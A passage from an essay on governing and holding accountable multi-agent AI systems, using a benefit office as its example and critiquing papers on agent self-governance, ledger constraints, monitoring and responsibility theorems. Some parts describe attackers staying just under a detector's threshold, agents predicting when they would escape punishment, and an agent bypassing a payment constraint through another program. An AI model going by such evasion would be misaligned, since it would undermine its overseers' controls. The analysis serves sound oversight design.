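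The agents easily drafted laws that would reduce the group to a size the lake could feed, but they rejected nearly all of them. Across the three conditions, proposals with a preview naming the agent to be removed made up 16.9% of the total, and only 1.6% of them passed.

To find out why, the researcher held one removal law fixed and changed what the voters saw. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Misunderstanding alone does not explain the difference, since two-thirds of voters on the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons. A gap remained even when voters were given the full program code.

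Under fatal scarcity, survival rose to 27.5% when the models could reason for longer, and to the same level when they started with a shared reserve of 100 units. With longer reasoning, the agents removed members in every successful run, whereas all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs with the reserve. Survival was only 15% when one agent could pass laws alone.

The study covers one resource, small groups and a limited set of possible laws, and its author cautions that other voting rules, prompts or memory designs might change the results. Even so, the finding about previews applies to any organisation that votes on rules. If caseworkers vote on a stricter risk score, the ballot should state how many families would probably lose their payments and when. The success of the reserve also suggests that the office should keep some reviewing hours spare, so that it less often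 has to decide whose claim goes unread.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted for with rules that an outside search program found and imposed. In one of its three settings, six agents each received 10 tokens a round and could put them into a common pool, which grew by half before the agents shared it. On a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, the agents scored 0.472 under the imposed rules, 0.376 under their own rules and 0.336 with no rules.

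The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, so contributing destroyed value. The imposed rules still required agents to contribute everything, and they did worst, scoring 0.477 compared with 0.536 for the agents' own rules and 0.513 for no rules. The agents who voted could see the new conditions, but nobody revised the imposed rules. The experiment therefore compares revisable rules with fixed ones as much as it compares insiders with outsiders.

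Niranjani and colleagues also report that in 30 runs, agents never voted to make members pay to punish others. The agents did propose milder measures, such as a 5% penalty for contributing too little.

### Who should make the rules

The strongest reason for leaving the rules to management is that managers control the staff, budget and contracts. They can therefore carry out a change, and a forum knows whom to question about it. But managers often learn of problems late, and they may prefer a rule that makes their own figures look good, such as one that counts closed claims.

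Caseworkers and tenants notice faults sooner than others do, and tenants suffer most of the harm from errors. These are good reasons to let both groups make some of the rules, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that most efforts at participation in AI only inform or consult people. The main weakness of letting them make rules is that those who take part may not represent everyone else. Tenants at risk of eviction have little time for meetings, and caseworkers might vote for fewer flags just to reduce their work.

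A third option is polycentric governance, in which several bodies with overlapping powers make and check rules independently. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) favour this approach in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, with local experiments, documented goals and human-led audits. They warn against answering every problem with another layer of software controllers that leaves people out.

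The best argument for overlap is that one body can catch what another misses. If the benefit office ignores a bad fraud check, the tribunal, the council or another of the vendor's customers may still act. But each body may also wait for the others to act, or they may give the office conflicting orders. Almeida and colleagues themselves describe today's patchwork of AI governance as a weak regime without a clear centre.

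An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that no set of instructions can cover every situation an agent will meet. In one example, an elected official messages a retailer's purchasing agent, wanting it to drop a supplier because the supplier opposed his re-election. The essay argues that agents need "normative competence", the ability to work out which acts a community currently punishes and to adjust their behaviour.

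It proposes "Model Specification Institutions" to help them. Bodies such as citizens' assemblies or expert panels would set standards, provide examples and answer agents' questions as they arise. People would still decide the rules, but agents would interpret and help enforce them, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that break the law.

Learning to predict what will be punished could let agents keep up with changing norms without new instructions. The main weakness is that an agent good at predicting punishment may also be good at predicting when it will escape punishment. The essay therefore separates competence from compliance, which means following the rules even when nobody would punish a breach. It proposes a research agenda for building both but does not yet test whether the combination works.

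The benefit office can adopt different positions among these for different rules, dividing the power to change them according to who has the relevant knowledge and who would suffer from a mistake. The arrangement below assumes that the council has renegotiated the vendor's contract.

| Rule | Who may propose a change | Who decides | Check before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flags a week | Caseworkers and the vendor | Caseworkers can lower it for two weeks; after that, the manager decides | A sample of unflagged claims, to see what the office would miss |
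| Agents' instructions and training | Engineers, caseworkers and agents | The manager | A rerun of past claims with known answers |
| New version of the fraud-check agent | The vendor | The director | The same rerun, with all four agents together |
| Review deadlines and payments during a review | Tenants' groups and reviewers | The council | Public consultation |
| Who may change each of these rules | Anyone affected | The council | A public vote by councillors |

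Caseworkers can make immediate changes to flags because they see problems first, but these changes expire so that caseworkers can't permanently reduce their own work by weakening fraud control. Agents may propose changes but can't vote on them, because agents' votes in GovSim-SelfGovern depended too much on how the question was worded, and because an agent's operator could gain votes by making copies of it.

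The second row also covers the corrections that have been changing the assessment agent each week. The engineers would collect them, retrain a copy of the agent and test it on the past claims, and the manager would decide whether to deploy it. A useful correction might then take a month to reach other tenants, but someone would have to approve any new behaviour, such as refusing nine in ten flagged claims, before it affected any family.

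## What can and cannot be guaranteed

Suppose the council asks the director to guarantee that the benefit office will never again refuse a family that qualifies. She could not promise that under any set of rules, but she could make several narrower promises, some much stronger than others.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is by construction, where a hard constraint makes the forbidden act impossible whatever the agent tries. A statistical guarantee, such as one from an audit sample, limits how often errors occur but allows some. With a guarantee by stipulation, such as strict liability, the council decides that somebody will answer or pay for errors but does not limit them.

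| Kind | What the director could promise | What the promise depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| By construction | The system will not stop a payment without a caseworker's confirmation | The constraint covers every route, and the rule is the right one | Harm from acts that the rule does not mention |
| Statistical | Fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong, with 95% confidence | A random sample, and no change in the agents or the claims | Which families are among the errors |
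| By stipulation | The office will compensate every family it wrongly refuses | Money, and somebody who discovers the error | The refusal itself |

A guarantee by construction holds only under two conditions. The first is that every relevant act passes through the constraint. If payments can also be cancelled in the finance department's accounting program, and the payment agent has a login for it, a constraint in the payment system does not prevent the agent from cancelling payments there. Engineers can find such routes by listing every account and program that can change a payment.

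The second condition is that the rule matches what the office intended. The office wants no family to lose its money without a review, so it blocks any stop or reduction in payments that a caseworker has not confirmed. The agent could still move the payment date to the week after the rent is due, or enter a wrong digit in the bank details. A caseworker could also confirm a stop without reading the file. In each case the constraint is enforced, but the family still goes without its money. A list of accounts would not reveal these gaps, so the office will find them only if somebody thinks of them or a tenant complains.

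The exact wording of a guarantee also matters. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that monitors networks of software agents and intervenes when they break rules. It offers a proof that the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100% if interventions cost more than an adversary expects to gain, but a share of 99% would satisfy this. The cost also includes the supervisor's own computing and messages, and it is unclear why spending more on those would deter an adversary. In the paper's simulations, which are more informative, the system reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of 324 test settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%.

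### Replacing the model

A guarantee by construction should survive a change of model, because the constraint lies outside the model. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this in a simulated mining settlement, where software agents have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. The agents can attempt anything, but a central ledger checks each attempt against the state of the simulated world and accepts or refuses it.

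The researchers chose five properties in advance. There is only one accepted history, and the ledger gives a reason whenever it refuses an invalid act. A restarted agent can recover its duties from the record. The ledger never accepts the same work twice, and it never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then interfered with the agents in four ways:

- They removed the filter that decides which observations the agents store. Stored beliefs rose from about 800 to 44,000, and accepted acts fell from about 17 to 6 per run.
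- They shut agents down in the middle of a task and restarted them as fresh sessions.
- They replaced the original programs with a language model. In quiet weeks, accepted acts rose from 16–18 to 321–429 per run. When somebody else had reserved a resource, the original agents tried to use it about 40 times, but the language model gave up after one to three attempts.
- They sent the agents a false report about goods that had never existed. Over six runs, agents that accepted the report made 5,455 attempts to act on it, and the ledger refused them all. Agents set to distrust the source made none.

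All five properties held in every run, though the evidence for the last one is weaker. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. Marsden and colleagues describe that property as "held" and the other four as "load-tested". An office could usefully apply the same distinction to its own controls, because a payment cap's clean record is not evidence that it works if no agent has ever reached it.

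These experiments have two limits that matter for the benefit office. No agent had a goal that rewarded getting round the ledger, so the experiments leave open what would happen if one did. The ledger also had direct access to the truth, because the settlement exists only in the simulation. The office's database can contain a wrong income figure, and a constraint that compares payments with the database would let the resulting wrong payment through. The experiments also used a single simulated world, with only three runs in each condition.

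A constraint also does not make an agent competent. The agents that believed the false report wasted about 900 attempts per run. If a caseworker had to deal with each refused attempt, the office would lose a lot of time even if it made no wrong payments.

### Breaches that look like compliance

Statistical guarantees and enforcement both depend on somebody recognising a breach. Suppose a log shows that a caseworker had a file open for ten minutes. She may have read it, or she may have left her desk. If both leave the same entry, any test of the log that flags caseworkers who didn't read the file will also flag those who did. More auditors or a better program will not help if they have only the same entries to work from. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout analysed this kind of limit formally in 2013.

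The office can avoid the problem by collecting different evidence. For example, it could ask the caseworker to enter the number of months the payslips cover, which she can find only in the file. This changes the rule as well as the monitoring, because she can now comply by finding one number and ignoring the rest of the file.

It can also look for patterns over many cases. Suppose the office plants errors among the claims, and a caseworker who reads her files catches half the errors. She would miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. Ten misses in a row are therefore good evidence that a caseworker does not read her files, even though no single entry proves it.

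Monitors of large systems usually see even less. Alqithami assumes that no auditor sees the whole network and that some records go missing. He sets his detector so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate even if 20% of events are missing or out of order. But the detector may still miss many attacks. His threat model includes attackers who know the threshold and stay just under it.

Monitoring can also miss a fault by measuring the wrong thing. In another experiment by Marsden and colleagues, a simulated tribunal decided who had caused a series of mine collapses. When a new reading replaced an earlier one, the evidence normally included a note of the earlier reading. When the researchers removed half or more of these notes, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102 verdicts. The number of verdicts and the share left unexplained did not change, and one of the health indicators improved.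 The fault showed up only in a count of sudden alarms, which fell from 35 to zero. In the benefit office, the refusal rate could look normal while the intake agent records one month's pay as a year's average, so the office should monitor the quality of the income records as well as the decisions.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Even if the office can always guarantee that somebody pays, people may still disagree about who is responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove mathematically that above a certain level of AI autonomy, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility among individual participants. If the proof holds, some organisations have a responsibility gap that better records or audits cannot remove.

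They represent responsibility as shares, which people and AI agents can both hold, and require four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a participant has a share only if its conduct affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability*: a participant's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what it did and what it knew at the time.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant has a share above some fixed minimum.
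- *Completeness*: for every type of outcome, the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to organisations with a mixed feedback loop, which is one that includes at least one person and at least one AI agent. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model.

An agent's autonomy is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, with each measured from 0 to 1. The treatment model scores 0.25 and 0.70, so its autonomy is 0.175. The theorem uses *a*, the lowest autonomy of any agent in the loop.

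For a loop of *n* participants, the proof has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By attributability, everybody else has a share of 0.
2. A lemma states that no member of the loop, human or AI, can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each member's prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from it.
3. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
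4. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, which is when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold 1 − 1/*n* is called the "Accountability Horizon". If an organisation has several mixed loops, *n* is the size of the smallest. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity, although non-vacuity can lower the threshold if the minimum share is high.

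In the hospital example, *n* is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. With an autonomy of 0.175, the shares could add up to as much as 3 × 0.825 = 2.475, which is more than enough to assign all the responsibility. If the autonomy were 0.8, each member could bear at most 0.2, including the physician, who is the only person in the loop. The shares would then add up to at most 0.6, leaving at least 0.4 unassigned.

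Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an organisation above the threshold has to reduce its agents' autonomy or give up some of the axioms. They also conclude that audits and oversight boards do not help, and that transparency helps only if it makes the agents more predictable, which counts as reducing their autonomy. Organisations without mixed loops, they say, do not have this problem, however autonomous their agents are.

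In the benefit office, the caseworkers and the assessment agent influence each other directly. If one caseworker is involved, this loop has two members, so the threshold would be 0.5.

### Problems with the proof

The steps from the lemma to the contradiction are valid, but the axioms conflict even without AI. Suppose a caseworker in an office with no computers decides a claim by rolling a die, to be refused on a six, and she rolls a six. She knew the probability of a refusal was one in six, so foreseeability limits her share of the responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the other 5/6 remains unassigned, although most people would say she is entirely responsible.

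The die example has no agent and no feedback loop, yet no allocation satisfies the axioms, which contradicts the claim that organisations without mixed loops can always assign responsibility. The proof that legitimate allocations exist below the threshold assumes that the participants' foreseen probabilities for an outcome add up to at least 1. In the die example, they add up to 1/6. Tibebu and Shemtaga base this assumption on a legal test of causation, which asks whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. That test does not concern how likely the harm seemed beforehand.

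The conflict is very common. It arises whenever there are more types of outcome than participants, even if the agents have no autonomy. On any one occasion, the probabilities that a participant gives to all the possible outcomes add up to 1. Suppose three participants handle a claim with four possible outcomes: a correct award, a wrong award, a correct refusal and a wrong refusal. Their probabilities add up to 3, but completeness requires at least 1 for each outcome, or 4 altogether, so some outcome must lack a full allocation.

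Separately, the proof of the lemma in step 2 shows only that a participant has little information about what an autonomous agent will do. It does not follow that the participant must give the outcome a low probability, because a common outcome can be predicted without information about the particular case. If 80% of claims end in an award, a caseworker who knows nothing about the assessment agent can still foresee an award with a probability of 0.8. If the agent's autonomy is 0.8, the lemma would cap that probability at 0.2.

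An earlier step in the paper's appendix avoids this mistake. It limits the foreseen probability to

P(*o*) + √(*I*/2),

where P(*o*) is how common the outcome is and *I* is the participant's information about it. The lemma leaves out the first term. With that term restored, three participants who have no information could foresee an award with a combined probability of 2.4, and the contradiction disappears. For a wrong refusal that affects 3% of claims, they would reach only 0.09, so most of the responsibility would remain unassigned. The difference between the two cases comes from how common the outcome is, and the agents' autonomy is the same in both.

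The threshold also changes in the wrong direction as the loop grows, rising from 0.5 for two participants to 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. With an autonomy of 0.8, three participants cannot bear all the responsibility, but six can, because six shares of 0.2 make 1.2. A manager could therefore remove the shortfall by sending each decision past three more people. According to the problem of many hands, adding people should make it harder to establish who is responsible. The theorem does not capture that difficulty because it concerns only whether the shares can add up to 1, not whether a forum could find out who did what.

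The paper's computer experiments do not settle any of this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random organisations and found unassigned responsibility only above the threshold, but they calculated the unassigned amount with the theorem's own formula. They say the experiments check the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real organisations.

Even if the theorem were sound, an office might struggle to apply it. In the paper's example of a trading firm, the lowest autonomy is 0.621 and the threshold is 0.667. Autonomy is the product of two components, so an error of 0.03 in each could change it by up to about 0.06, enough to put the firm above the threshold.

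### The replies to these objections

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipate the objection that completeness demands too much. If the shares need only add up to some smaller number γ, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/*n*. With γ = 0.5 and three participants, the threshold is about 0.83, so the impossibility would no longer apply to the hospital with an autonomy of 0.8. It would still apply at higher levels of autonomy. They regard the choice of γ as a value judgement. This is a fair reply to somebody who accepts the other axioms, but it does not help with the die, where γ would have to fall to 1/6 before the caseworker could count as fully accountable.

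They prefer to keep γ at 1, partly because the law has long rejected partial allocation. Under joint and several liability, a court can make any one of several defendants pay for all of an indivisible harm. This is a good argument for compensating victims in full, but it also counts against the foreseeability axiom, because the court does not reduce what a defendant owes to the probability that she foresaw.

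The foreseeability axiom has its own legal source, the idea that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. This idea applies when nobody knows who caused the harm. If a factory was 30% likely to have caused an illness, for example, it might pay 30% of the damages. The caseworker with the die certainly caused the refusal, so a proportional rule would make her fully liable.

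Their most constructive suggestion is to assign responsibility to groups as well as individuals, again with joint and several liability as a precedent, but they leave the method to a later paper. It might help where several people's actions combine in ways that nobody can separate. However, a group may also give a rare outcome only a low probability. As long as foresight limits each share of responsibility, part of the responsibility for rare accidents will stay unassigned.

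Foreseeability matters for blame as a test of whether somebody is at fault at all, which is how Thompson uses it. A person who knew of a one-in-six risk can be at fault and then bear full responsibility.

### Responsibility voids

Philosophers had been studying similar problems in human committees long before the theorem. One is the responsibility void, a group decision for which no individual member is responsible. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) gives the example of a committee that invites a job candidate for interview only if a majority thinks she meets each of three criteria.

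| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Result for the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is her research good? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Does she teach well? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Is she a reliable administrator? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Does she meet all three criteria? | No | No | No | Yes, so it invites her |

Suppose a committee votes on whether a candidate meets each of three criteria, and invites her if a majority says yes on all three. Every member thinks she fails one criterion, but she wins a majority on each, so the committee invites her. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that if such a decision turns out to be a mistake, nobody is responsible, since all the members opposed the result.

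Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees disagree with such conclusions, which they called too quick in an early draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome if she could act autonomously, contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Each committee member could have answered "no" to all three questions. If A had done so, she and B would have formed a majority against the candidate's teaching, and the committee would not have invited the candidate. By this test, all three members are responsible.

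This answer assumes that members may vote against their honest opinion. That may be reasonable in a political committee, but an official who has to record what she finds in a file should not write something false to block a refusal. The void returns when members have a duty to be honest, and Braham and van Hees call it a normative void because a moral rule creates it.

Duijf and Van De Putte reply that voids can arise under some procedures even if members may vote strategically. They prove that voids cannot arise in this case if the decision is monotonic, which roughly means that changing the answer on a given criterion from "no" to "yes" always pushes the decision in the same direction, if it has any effect. The committee's rule is monotonic, because another "yes" can only help the candidate.

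A small change to the rule removes this protection. Suppose the committee discusses a candidate unless its three majority answers are all "yes" or all "no". The members vote as in the table, so the committee skips the discussion and misses something important. Before the vote, each member thought that the others were equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to any question. On that assumption, the chance of skipping the discussion is 28/64 (about 44%) if she gives three identical answers and 12/64 (about 19%) if she gives any mixture. All three members gave mixed answers, so none of them had a better way to avoid the outcome, and nobody is responsible for it.

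This kind of rule is quite plausible in an organisation with AI agents. For instance, the benefit office might save caseworkers' time by reviewing only claims on which its checks disagree. It could remove the void by letting any participant demand a review, because anyone who failed to do so would then have had a better alternative. But the alternative must also be reasonable, and a caseworker with time for only 18 of her 50 files cannot reasonably demand a review of the other 32.

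Voids can arise without a vote. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success. Voids can also arise when everyone has a justified but false belief about the situation. Braham and van Hees once thought such cases too peculiar to worry about, but later accepted that their argument was not very convincing outside committees.

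Their notion of completeness is much less demanding than the one in the Accountability Horizon theorem. It requires only that every feature of an outcome has somebody responsible for it, and shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. By this standard the caseworker who rolled the die is responsible, because she could have read the file instead.

Braham and van Hees also prove an impossibility theorem: if a procedure has no voids, and everyone who is responsible is responsible for exactly the same features of the outcome, then one person must be able to dictate the outcome. Organisations that share power must therefore accept either voids or what they call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features.

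One example of fragmentation is a hiring committee whose three candidates tie. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben, who works in the same field as Alice. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, who works in another field.

The theorem has two limits. It counts almost any feature of an outcome as relevant, so some voids may concern things that nobody cares about. It also shows that a void or fragmentation can occur under every such procedure, but not how often. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, because a void could let the managers behind a disaster escape blame. But under fragmentation, people can argue endlessly about whose part was worse.

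### What a designer can still conclude

Fragmented responsibility is mostly an advantage for the benefit office, because the vendor, the engineers and the manager can each answer for their own part in the refusal. The office needs to assign percentages of responsibility only when it divides the cost of compensation, and it can settle those beforehand in the vendor's contract.

The office should not use 1 − 1/*n* as a safety limit for its agents, because an office may be unable to find out who caused an error even below this threshold, and may have no difficulty above it. Some of the advice that Tibebu and Shemtaga derive from the theorem is still sensible for other reasons. For example, they suggest that agents should not adapt to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. This makes a refusal easier to investigate, because the version of the agent that made it stays in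 use for longer.

The designer should also look for responsibility voids, which are decisions that no participant has a reasonable way to prevent. One way is to ask everyone involved what they could do to make each possible harmful outcome less likely, given their time, information and permissions. If nobody has a good answer, the organisation can give somebody the means to act before anyone is harmed. Some voids will remain because nobody imagined the outcome. Compensation without proof of fault is most useful in those cases, because the people harmed can receive it even if an inquiry finds nobody to blame.
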